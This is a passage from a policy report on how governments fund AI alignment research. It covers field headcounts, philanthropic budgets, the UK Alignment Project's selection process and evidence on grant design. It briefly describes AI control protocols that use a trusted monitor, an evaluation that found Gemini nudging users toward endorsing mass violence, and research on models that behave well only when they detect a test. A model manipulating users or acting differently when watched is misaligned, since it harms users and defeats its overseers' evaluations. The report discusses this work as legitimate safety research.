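# How governments can fund AI alignment research beyond the established labs

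## Who does alignment research, who pays for it, and why funders want new entrants

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend and remain under human oversight. For years a few nonprofits and university groups did most of it with charitable funding. Then the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier labs, hired their own alignment teams. The best known of these labs are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since about 2023, governments have also funded the work through grants, research programs and public institutes. Such institutes have spread to more countries, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

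One example of alignment research is AI control, an agenda that the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. Researchers assume a capable model may be working against its users and look for a procedure that stays safe anyway. In a simple version, the capable model writes code, a weaker model that the researchers trust scores each piece for suspicion, and people inspect the highest-scoring pieces. The researchers then measure how much sabotage gets through for a given amount of human checking.

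An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, and people use it to judge the system's safety. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, built one that checks whether a model will try to talk a user into a harmful belief. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) recounts that Google's Gemini would push users toward endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

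### Who does the work

For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a researcher listed every AI safety organization they could find and estimated its full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. They estimated that 604 people did technical work at 67 active organizations, about double their 2022 estimate of 300. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Adding up the technical staff by type of employer gives 90 people at frontier labs (counting Meta), about 130 in university groups, 51 in government bodies (50 of them at the UK's AI Security Institute) and some 330 at nonprofits and small companies.

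The lab figure is almost certainly too low. The list has 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, but one commenter said DeepMind's safety team has more than 40. The researcher conceded that the method misses staff who work on safety only some of the time.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, made a rough count for Bloomberg of safety staff inside the labs. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, the count was about 373 full-time people among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. OpenAI accounted for about 200, against 15 in the earlier list. Definitions probably explain much of that gap, since alignment research, attack testing, content moderation and policy are different jobs and Olson's tally has no definition of "safety role". Replacing the earlier number with Olson's raises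 the labs' share of the technical field from 15% to about two-fifths.

Better data may come from a map of the whole field that MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, commissioned in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), written by the contractor who did the counting, describes pitfalls such as one person turning up in senior positions at four organizations and some charities spending only a tenth or a quarter of their effort on AI. Alignment research at the labs is concentrated in a few companies. The contractor was surprised to find that xAI and DeepSeek "basically don't have safety teams", and outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to both companies and to the French company Mistral.

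### Who pays

Philanthropy is the easiest funding to total. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from the grant platform Manifund, updated on November 1, 2026, lists giving by the main funders. Its rows sum to roughly $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, made up about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total.

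These totals are rough. Manifund took Coefficient's 2025 figure of $409 million from two funds' public grant lists, which omit some large grants. Several of the 2026 numbers are targets from job postings, and the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate made before the foundation had published its list of safety grants. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. The totals also cover policy work, training and events as well as research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives narrower figures, covering technical safety, security and field-building, of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026, with $352 million of that committed in August.

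Companies mostly keep secret what they spend on their own safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That figure covers one week at one company and uses the company's own definition of safety. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of that went to research (a guess, since much of the compute serves customers), 6% would come to about $200 million in one quarter, more than a third of what all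 the listed philanthropies gave in 2025.

Publications are a worse guide to company effort. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 378 posts and papers from three labs, and found OpenAI's safety share rising and Anthropic's falling. Readers pointed out that the tally missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that labs publish very little of the work that makes their main models more capable.

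Public funding for alignment research looks comparatively small. Manifund's totals exclude government programs, so the figures have to be gathered program by program. The UK's Alignment Project has pooled more than £27 million (about $36 million), partly from companies and foundations. AI Forge, a US program for university research, offers awards of about $1.5 million each. A government that enters the field in 2026 is a minor funder and has to ask what it can fund that Coefficient will not.

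### Two kinds of incumbent

A common view is that governments should pay for people whom nobody else is paying. A new entrant is a person or organization that has never had funding for this kind of work. Frontier labs are incumbents because they have the models, the computers and the money for salaries. A university, nonprofit or contractor can also become an incumbent, called a repeat winner here, by winning award after award from the same funder.

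Many alignment organizations receive philanthropic funding repeatedly. In 2026, Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, received a three-year renewal of $68 million, more than double its support over the previous four years. FAR.AI announced a package from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. By contrast, BlueDot Impact, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, according to Manifund. The funding recommended for Redwood is more than seven times that total.

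A funder that finds a good team should usually keep paying it. But this habit can become lock-in, the tendency of a program to keep paying the same recipients, and the way these funders find projects encourages it. Coefficient mostly finds grantees through its own research. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, does not respond to most proposals, and the Astralis Foundation does not accept unsolicited requests. The funders themselves hardly change either. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big ones had all been around for a long time.

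A public program can exclude one kind of incumbent and still be dominated by the other. A fund that excludes every company could spend its whole budget on the same five nonprofits each year, while one that accepts only first-time applicants could end up with projects that all use one lab's models and computing credits to study questions that suit the lab.

### Is breadth worth paying for?

Breadth of participation means how many and what kinds of organizations apply and win, above all the share of new entrants. People who want broader participation often begin by arguing that labs need more outside scrutiny. Labs test their own models but seldom publish the results in a form outsiders can compare. According to AI News's summary of the *AI Index Report 2026*, only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks that Stanford tracked, and most frontier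 models had none on fairness, security or human agency. The Gemini case shows what an outside tester can add, but it is a better argument for independence from the labs than for new entrants, because FAR.AI is a repeat winner.

Labs also have little reason to pursue some questions. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, argues that companies will fix failures that drive customers away, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. They are less likely to pay for basic research into the unexpected abilities that models acquire, for defenses against attacks by foreign states, or for studying accidents among many interacting AI agents, where nobody is clearly liable. OpenAI accepts in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and that the field needs outside work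 that would still matter if today's dominant methods fail.

A third argument is that the field is small, even if the true number of technical researchers is twice the estimated 600. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them. Private funding could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen to safety funding if the frontier labs lost 80% of their value, since the OpenAI Foundation and probably several of the large individual donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. Public budgets do not depend on AI share prices in the same way.

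The labs, however, have the models, the staff and the engineering. OpenAI says in the same post that alignment research is often hard for outsiders to do when it needs frontier models and a great deal of computing power. Results from a small, old model may not carry over to a new one. Experienced supervisors are also scarce, so if funders spread their money across fifty new groups, many may have nobody senior enough to catch their mistakes, and the work may be weaker.

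The evidence on that last worry is thin. In 2026 a small open fund called grantmaking.ai received 581 applications for $1 million. Its reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and the fund paid for 33 at about $30,000 each, according to Manifund. The reviewers endorsed only a minority of applications, but that was still nearly three times as many as the fund could pay for. Kraprayoon points to an older US program of small, quick science grants in which more than 10% of projects led to transformative results, but it is hard to judge how good that is without the same figure for larger grants.

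The dispute turns less on average quality than on additionality, meaning the work that happened because of the funding and would not have happened without it. Suppose a repeat winner proposes a project worth 10 points, and there is an 80% chance that some other funder would pay for it anyway. A government that funds it buys 2 points of extra research. A newcomer's project is worth only 4 points but has a 10% chance of going ahead without help, so funding it buys 3.6. These numbers are invented, and at 2 points the newcomer loses. But as philanthropy for established groups grows, the chance that they would find the money elsewhere grows with it, and the case for spending public money on newcomers gets stronger. (A crash of the kind Chen worries about would push the other way.)

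### Five ways to pay

Governments have five main instruments for funding alignment research. A grant funds a project that the applicant proposes, and the applicant has no obligation to succeed. Under a contract, an agency buys specified research or a service, such as an evaluation. A program manager is an official with a budget and a fixed term who designs a research program, picks teams, and redirects or stops them. A prize is a sum that a sponsor promises to whoever meets a stated goal first or best. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy, at a set price, a product that does not exist yet.

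| Instrument | What the money buys | Who specifies the problem | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Effort | Mostly the applicant, within the terms of the call | The funder |
| Contract | Effort, or a finished service | The agency, unless the call lets applicants propose the problem | The agency if it reimburses costs; the contractor if the price is fixed |
| Program manager | Effort, in stages | The manager sets the goal and the teams propose methods | The funder, until the manager stops the team |
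| Prize | Results | The sponsor | The contestants |
| Advance market commitment | Results | The funder, who sets the specification and the price | The developer |

Economists distinguish push funding, which pays for effort before any results exist, from pull funding, which pays only for results. Grants and most research contracts are push funding, while prizes and advance market commitments are pull funding.

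A prize requires no track record, so a newcomer can win it, but they have to pay for the work first and may get nothing. A grant pays up front, but its reviewers have to guess who will do well, and a long publication list makes that guess easier. Pull funding, such as a prize, also requires the funder to describe success in advance. That is possible for some security engineering but very hard for a question like whether a model will stay honest once it is more capable than its overseers. Kraprayoon also divides funding by the maturity of the work, with quick grants for basic research and advance market commitments for work with clear technical milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large models.

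### Measuring breadth, quality and additionality

The share of winners who are first-time recipients is the simplest measure of breadth, but it can count established researchers as newcomers when they lead new organizations. In 2026, Coefficient made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. A good measure tracks people as well as organizations, and compares winners with the whole pool of applicants, since a program cannot fund newcomers who never apply.

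The other common measure is how concentrated the awards are. An analyst can calculate the share of money that went to the top few recipients, or square each recipient's share and add the squares. If ten recipients get 10% each, the sum of squares is 0.10. If one of the ten gets 55% and the other nine get 5% each, it is about 0.33.

Quality is harder to measure. Citations are easy to count, but they arrive slowly and favor well-known authors over newcomers. Adoption, meaning that someone uses the result, is closer to what a government wants. Google's new manipulation tests are one example. In another, the EvalEval Coalition, a small project with a $63,000 grant, built a data standard for evaluation results that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, adopted. Replication tests whether another team gets the same answer, and evaluation research is weak on this. Founders Pledge points out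 that the same model can get different scores on the same benchmark because testers did not record their conditions.

None of these measures shows what the funding caused. Winners usually do better than losers, but reviewers chose them because they already looked better. Regression discontinuity gets around this by comparing applicants just above and just below the award cutoff. Suppose a fund scores 300 proposals on a 100-point scale and pays for every one that gets 70 or more. Proposals that score 71 and 68 are probably about equally good, and the difference may come down to one reviewer's mood. Say 40 groups scored 70 to 72 and 40 scored 67 to 69, and three years later 24 of the narrow winners and 18 of the narrow losers are still doing alignment research. The narrow losers indicate how many winners would have stayed without the money, so the funding kept about six groups in the field.

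The method has serious limits in this field. It estimates the effect of funding only for applicants near the cutoff, and the effect on top-ranked winners may be much larger or smaller. It fails if officials nudge favored proposals over the cutoff. It also needs many applicants near the cutoff. Even in the example, a gap of six groups in forty could be luck, and a fund that pays for 33 projects will have only a handful close to the cutoff on either side.

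## Government grant programs for alignment and whom they have reached

The Alignment Project is the British government's main attempt to fund alignment research through an open competition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it on July 30, 2025, with £15 million (about $20 million) pooled from governments, companies and charities. That was a lot of money for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. (Coefficient's own, much larger total for that year covers more kinds of work.)

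The institute wanted people who had never worked on the subject as well as specialists. *The Alignment Project*, the UK government's official notice of the call, invited people "just beginning to explore" the research areas. Any university, nonprofit, start-up or independent team in the world could apply, though companies had to accept extra terms. Applicants had to address one of two broad questions: how to stop an AI system from doing the dangerous things it tries to do, or how to design a system that doesn't try. Within those limits they chose their own problem and method, so the call came close to an open topic, in which applicants propose both.

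### How the institute chose

UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage process. Applicants first had six weeks, until September 10, to submit an eligibility statement and a short expression of interest. Officials checked eligibility, and reviewers then judged each idea on five criteria: whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver, given its track record and budget.

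Each shortlisted applicant then spent four weeks developing a full proposal with a Research Sponsor, a member of the institute's staff. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, they worked on the budget, the execution plan and the "theory of change", the argument for how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers independent of the sponsors assessed the full proposals, and a moderation board weighed their assessments. Each organization in the funding coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

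The Research Sponsor should help newcomers more than any other part of this design. Groups that have worked on alignment for years already know which problems the institute cares about, while an economist or a physicist may have a good idea without knowing how to connect it to AI safety. But the institute rejected about seven in eight applicants based on their expressions of interest, before any of them had a sponsor. The published timetable also allowed only one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. If the institute kept to it, reviewers had to assess more than 100 applications a day, and at that speed they could be tempted to favor names they recognized.

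### The odds of winning

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The table compares those numbers with the figures for the institute's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants and for grantmaking.ai, the small private fund described in the previous section. The percentages for the two government programs are slightly too high because the institute reported the number of applications only as "800+" and "over 300".

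| Program | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Shortlisted, as share of applications | Funded, as share of shortlist | Funded, as share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 800+ | 101 | 60 | 13% | 59% | 7.5% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | 300+ | 82 | 20 | 27% | 24% | 6.7% |
| grantmaking.ai (private) | 581 | 91 (endorsed by reviewers) | 33 | 16% | 36% | 5.7% |

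The overall odds of getting a grant were similar, although the average Alignment Project grant was about 20 times the size of a grantmaking.ai one. The main difference is that the Alignment Project turned most applicants away early, which spared them the work of a full application but gave them only a short form to explain an unfamiliar idea.

Extra money also seems to have improved shortlisted applicants' chances. In February 2026, the institute announced the winners along with new partners and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. Across 60 projects, that is a mean of £450,000 each (about $600,000). UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. At the same average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or only a third of the shortlist, though the institute might have made the grants smaller instead.

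The winners came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, so applicants from the other 34 countries won nothing. Bad luck probably doesn't explain this. If each of the 34 had sent only one application with the average 7.5% chance of success, the probability that all of them failed would be 7%. With two applications each, it would be about 0.5%. Either the proposals from those countries were weaker on average or the reviewers favored familiar places, and the published totals don't show which.

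### Who won

The institute published a list of the winning projects. Eight of them, which the institute or the winners' employers have written about, show some of the range.

Professors at large American universities lead four of the projects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behavior, are applying that work to AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more. Ben Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi leads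 a study, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, of what data an AI agent needs in order to reflect what people honestly prefer.

Three grants went to researchers at specialist AI institutes. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, fellows of the Alberta AI institute Amii, received one each. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen, Germany, has a two-year grant for Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping to study whether models can recognize when they are being tested. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. The grant pays for five people to work on this full time.

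The eighth winner is LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio is one of the most famous researchers in AI and also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and the published selection steps don't give them a vote. Still, a program that wants outsiders to trust its choices would do better to avoid this overlap.

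None of the eight is a company, though companies could apply. But these projects were chosen for publicity, so they probably lean toward famous people and large institutions, and the other 52 may well be different.

Judging by the eight project leads, "new entrant" covers two different groups. Bergemann and Morris look like newcomers to alignment but are well established in economics. The Alignment Project was well suited to reaching people like them, because they have a track record to show reviewers and a university to administer the money. A 25-year-old with a good idea and no publications is also a new entrant, but none of the eight fits that description. Such people may be in the program as staff. If the ELLIS grant is typical, much of the money pays the salaries of junior researchers not named on the list.

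### What the list of winners can and cannot show

Some people and institutions appear on the list more than once. Van Roy is on two of the winning projects, and Stanford professors are on at least three.

It is harder to tell which project leaders are new to the field. A project's title doesn't show whether its leader has had alignment funding before, so an analyst has to check each name against other funders' records. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli, a Stanford physicist and neuroscientist who could pass for a newcomer in 2026, among the recipients of $16.6 million that Open Philanthropy recommended in April 2022. Those grants also came from an open call.

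The list also leaves out unsuccessful applicants, so it can't show whether newcomers won grants more or less often than others. The institute could work this out from its application forms, and it would be the most useful figure to add.

It is harder still to judge how much of this work would have happened without the grants. LawZero has a famous founder and would probably have found money elsewhere. Bergemann and Morris would presumably have kept doing research, but perhaps not on AI. For established academics, a grant may change the subject of the work more than the amount, which is still a gain if the new subject was short of people. The total is large enough to matter. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year including overheads (a guess), £27 million pays for 270 researcher-years, about twice what all the university groups counted in the previous section do in a year.

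The 41 shortlisted applicants who lost offer the best chance to measure this. They passed the same first screening as the 60 winners and had the same four weeks of help. In 2028, someone could compare the share of each group working on alignment. A strict regression discontinuity would be difficult because funders could score by their own criteria and there may be no single cutoff. The comparison would still be much better than counting the winners' papers.

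It is too early to judge the research. Projects run for 6 to 24 months, with a default of one year, and each ends with an evaluation report that the institute reviews. Grants that began around the start of 2026 will mostly finish in 2027 or later. For now, the program can be judged mainly on the people it has recruited and the questions they are asking.

### The second round

In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, and the program's site still listed that plan in March, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. By August the site instead carried a notice that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run further academic grant programs.

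The notice had no explanation. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had left with other members of its Alignment Team, which had run the program, to start the nonprofit Resolution. Irving (2026), in *Reflections on AISI*, gave family reasons for leaving and called the institute a favorite job. Nothing published ties the departures to the missing round, and the timing may be a coincidence. But the program's design depended on a few people. Giving each of 101 applicants a sponsor for four weeks takes staff who understand alignment well, and such people are scarce and have other offers. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project.

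When Irving left Google DeepMind, Irving thought that most useful safety work belonged inside the labs, which had access to the best models. Irving now calls this "a bad take", because the labs' safety teams work within a fairly narrow range of strategies and independent groups could try others. Resolution is one attempt to do that, but its founders write in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that they don't plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring, and that recruiting experienced researchers may reduce the opportunities for this group.

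Stopping and starting a program is harder on new entrants than on incumbents. An economist applying for the first time has to read the literature, find a collaborator who knows machine learning and work out what the funder means by alignment. Suppose this preparation takes eight weeks and each application takes two. If there is only one round, ten weeks of work gives a 7.5% chance of a grant. If there are two, twelve weeks gives about a 14% chance of winning at least once. (The weeks are invented, and the 14% figure assumes that the rounds are independent.) An established alignment group has already done the reading, so it needs only two weeks per application. The economist has a good reason to wait and see whether the program lasts, and if enough people do that, the applicants will mostly be people who were already in the field.

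Gaps between funding rounds also hurt newcomers who win grants. A one-year grant is enough to hire someone but not to keep them. A group with five funders can cover a few months between grants, but an economics department with a single alignment grant may have to let the researcher go, and its professors will return to subjects that have funding. The 41 applicants who narrowly missed funding had polished proposals ready for a summer round that did not open.

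Philanthropic funders may support some of these people, and might take a UK government grant seriously as a credential. But several of these funders look for projects themselves, so they have to notice a newcomer first.

The promised academic programs may also be narrower than the first round. If "academic" means universities only, they will exclude the start-ups and independent teams that could apply in 2025.

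### The institute's two smaller funds

The Systemic AI Safety Grants came first and had a broader subject. The institute announced the program at the Seoul AI Summit in 2024 to study the risks of putting AI into hospitals, banks, transport and other systems that people depend on. UK Research and Innovation, the main British research funding agency, ran the competition. More than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose the final 20, according to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Each project could receive up to £200,000, so the grants totaled at most £4 million.

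The published table of winners names a university first in 17 of its 20 entries. The other three begin with the Alan Turing Institute, the government's Health and Safety Executive, and Newton's Tree, a health technology company. Oxford comes first in three entries, Edinburgh and King's College London in two each, and 13 other organizations in one each. The awards are widely spread, with a sum of squared shares of 0.075 compared with a minimum of 0.05 for 20 projects, and they include places such as Coventry and Ulster that seldom appear in lists of AI safety groups. Every entry begins with a UK organization, and the only foreign partners are two Canadian institutions and one Australian university.

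Much of this work is not alignment research. Judging by the titles, about a quarter of the projects study how AI systems themselves behave, for example whether several AI agents playing a game will cooperate or collude. The others deal with subjects such as training for union workers, disinformation during emergencies, and AI in the courts. A government that counted all 20 as newcomers to alignment would be overstating its reach. The Alignment Project tried to bring in people from other fields while keeping the subject narrow, which is harder than gaining breadth by widening the subject.

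The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened its Challenge Fund on March 5, 2025. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security, such as how to stop people from getting around a model's safeguards, and also accepts other topics that bear on safe AI. Applicants submit an expression of interest and then develop a full proposal with a Research Sponsor, usually over two weeks. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, the fund is open only to universities and nonprofits, in the UK or abroad. The institute also asks applicants for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

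Funders can sensibly ask whether a project depends on their grant, but the answer is difficult to check. Every applicant has a reason to say that it does, and reviewers cannot see what would happen without the grant. A funder could get better evidence by asking applicants to list their other pending proposals, and by looking up a year later what the rejected applicants did.

### Canada and the United States

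Canada has joined Britain's Alignment Project as well as running its own program. CIFAR, the research organization that runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program, put $1 million into four projects within the Alignment Project, each of which gets up to $165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If these are Canadian dollars, the average of $250,000 per project is about £135,000, less than a third of the average across the whole Alignment Project.

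This is a cheap way for a smaller country to take part, since Britain had already found the applicants and built the review process. It doesn't necessarily reach new people. Two of the four awards went to Kong and Jiang, who already held CIFAR-funded research posts called Canada CIFAR AI Chairs (Amii, 2026), though the subject may have been new to them. Australia's AI Safety Institute also joined the coalition in February 2026.

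The United States tried a grant competition earlier. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the basic research at American universities, launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million program, with Open Philanthropy. It covered machine-learning systems of all kinds, including those that control physical machines, and asked for designs whose safety people could establish with high confidence. The foundation announced $10.9 million of awards in the first year and held a second competition in 2024, and then the program ended. It had the same weakness as the British one, because a researcher who took up the subject in response to the first call had only one more chance to apply.

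## How selection rules in grant competitions decide who wins

The Alignment Project needed rules to choose 60 awards from about 800 applications. It had to decide how much applicants should write, whether reviewers would see their track records, how large the awards would be and what to do with proposals that looked equally good. Each choice can help or hurt established researchers' chances. Alignment funders seem to have published no experiments with their own rules, so the evidence comes mostly from medicine, the humanities and general science funding.

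### What reviewers can tell apart

The most thorough studies are of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Expert panels score each application, and the NIH converts the scores into percentiles, where lower is better. It then funds applications roughly in order until the money runs out.

Researchers have compared the review scores of more than 130,000 funded grants with the papers and patents that followed. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The difference held even among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions, so reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV.

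Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many grants in the earlier study had scores too poor to win funding today. They kept only the 102,740 grants that scored 20 or better (lower is better), and most of the link between score and productivity disappeared. Scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the scores would rank them correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations. Only grants that scored 2 or better were clearly more productive.

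Both analyses are imperfect tests. Lindner and Nakamura, who worked at the NIH, pointed out in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) that nearly all funded grants have good scores, which makes any relationship between scores and results harder to see. The few grants that the agency funds despite worse scores are not a random sample, and applicants often fix the problems that reviewers found before the work begins. Reviewers may therefore judge proposals better than the 54% figure suggests.

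If the Alignment Project's reviewers were about as good as the NIH's, they could pick out the best 2% of 800 applications, or 16 projects, with some confidence. The other 44 of the 60 awards would go to proposals they could hardly rank.

Reviewers' errors may also be biased against novel proposals. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues recruited 142 faculty members at a medical research university and randomly assigned them to evaluate 150 grant proposals, for 2,130 evaluations in all. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than average ranked 4.5 percentile points lower. In a field of 800, that is 36 places, enough to lose a grant. Newcomers to alignment will often propose ideas that look odd to specialists, so this penalty would fall on the people the open call was trying to attract.

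### How one win leads to another

Sociologists call the tendency of past success to bring more success the Matthew effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) measured it in the main Dutch grant program for young scientists. The program had a hard cutoff, so the study could use a regression discontinuity, comparing recent PhDs who barely won a €250,000 grant with others who barely lost.

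Over the next eight years the narrow winners collected more than twice as much in other grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were no more productive by publications or citations, neither of which jumped at the cutoff. But 26% of them went on to win the program's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers, and their chance of becoming a full professor rose from 19% to 28%.

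Part of the gap arose because only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, against 59% of the narrow winners. Among applicants, about 25% of the losers and 44% of the winners succeeded. Reviewers therefore probably favored past winners too, though the first grant may instead have given winners time to write a better second proposal.

The Dutch program seems to be an extreme case. Across fourteen programs run by six funders in Europe and North America, 20% of applicants just above the funding cutoff won a later grant, compared with 18% of those just below it, and a gap that small could be due to chance. Past winners did not get better review scores, but they were more likely to reapply.

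*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) compared 408 winners of early-career awards from the UK's Medical Research Council with unsuccessful finalists, weighting the two groups so that they had similar records. Winners later raised much more money, but overall they did not publish more or get more citations. However, women who won were cited more than women who lost, possibly because the awards came with protected time, maternity cover and mentoring.

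The easiest lesson for an alignment funder to apply concerns rejection letters. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that near-winners don't conclude that another attempt is hopeless. Newcomers are probably the most likely to conclude this, because they have no earlier wins to weigh against the rejection.

### Funding people instead of projects

Selection on track record is not always a mistake, and one well-known study suggests that funders should do more of it. In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop the most ambitious of his three proposed projects. He put most of the grant into it anyway, and the work later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* to ask whether short grants with strict renewals push scientists toward safe work.

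The Howard Hughes Medical Institute is a large American charity that funds scientists rather than projects. It typically appoints them for five years and reviews them leniently the first time. If it ends an appointment, it funds the scientist for two more years while they look for other money. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health lasts three to five years, covers a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

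The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom still depended on the NIH. The economists gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. The appointees published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, which fits the idea that they were taking bigger risks.

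But weighting can only correct for differences that the researchers measured, and the institute also gives its scientists generous budgets. The blog Nintil called the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubted that the model would work beyond a narrow elite.

This program is close to useless for finding newcomers, because universities nominate the candidates and the jury looks for scientists who have already had a major success on their own. A government could copy its tolerance for failure without its selection rule, for example by adding a guaranteed year of reduced funding to the end of each grant.

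### What applying costs

Suppose 800 applicants compete for 60 awards worth £27 million in total. Luebber, Krach and colleagues surveyed applicants to a German fund and found that a full proposal took the lead applicant 39 hours and collaborators another 33 (*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, 2025). At 72 hours per proposal, the 800 applicants and their collaborators would spend 57,600 hours, or 960 hours per award. The total equals 36 years of work at 1,600 hours a year. Three reviews per proposal, at the German average of 1.9 hours each, would add only about 4,500 hours.

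The German proposals were short, at most 9,000 characters. Australian health researchers spent an average of 34 working days (272 hours) on each proposal, according to *Assessing health research grant applications*. At that rate, applying to the same competition would take 136 years of work, about half the roughly 270 years of research that the £27 million would fund (the estimate from the previous section).

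Now add a first stage, in which everyone writes two pages and only 100 people go on to a full proposal. Assume that two pages take 20 hours. (The German fund's first form, a mere 1,500 characters, took almost 11.)

| Design | Hours per full proposal | Applicants' total time | As a share of the research the awards buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, short proposal | 72 | 36 years | 13% |
| Two stages, short proposal | 72 | 14.5 years | 5% |
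| One stage, long proposal | 272 | 136 years | 50% |
| Two stages, long proposal | 272 | 27 years | 10% |

A two-page first stage saves time only if applicants write it quickly. In one Australian program, applications with a 1,200-word limit took an average of seven days, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. If the first stage required 56 hours, the second design in the table would take 32.5 years of work, nearly as much as having everyone write a full short proposal. UK health researchers quoted in *An in-depth exploration of researcher experiences of time and effort* felt that two-stage processes just moved the work to the first stage.

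Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, offer an explanation. In their model, effort depends on what a grant is worth and how many there are, whatever the length of the form. Each scientist has an idea of value *v* and chooses how strong a proposal to write. Winning brings *v* plus a private reward *v₀*, such as a promotion. Writing costs research time, although the scientist recovers a fraction *k* of it by thinking the idea through. The scientist picks the strength that maximizes

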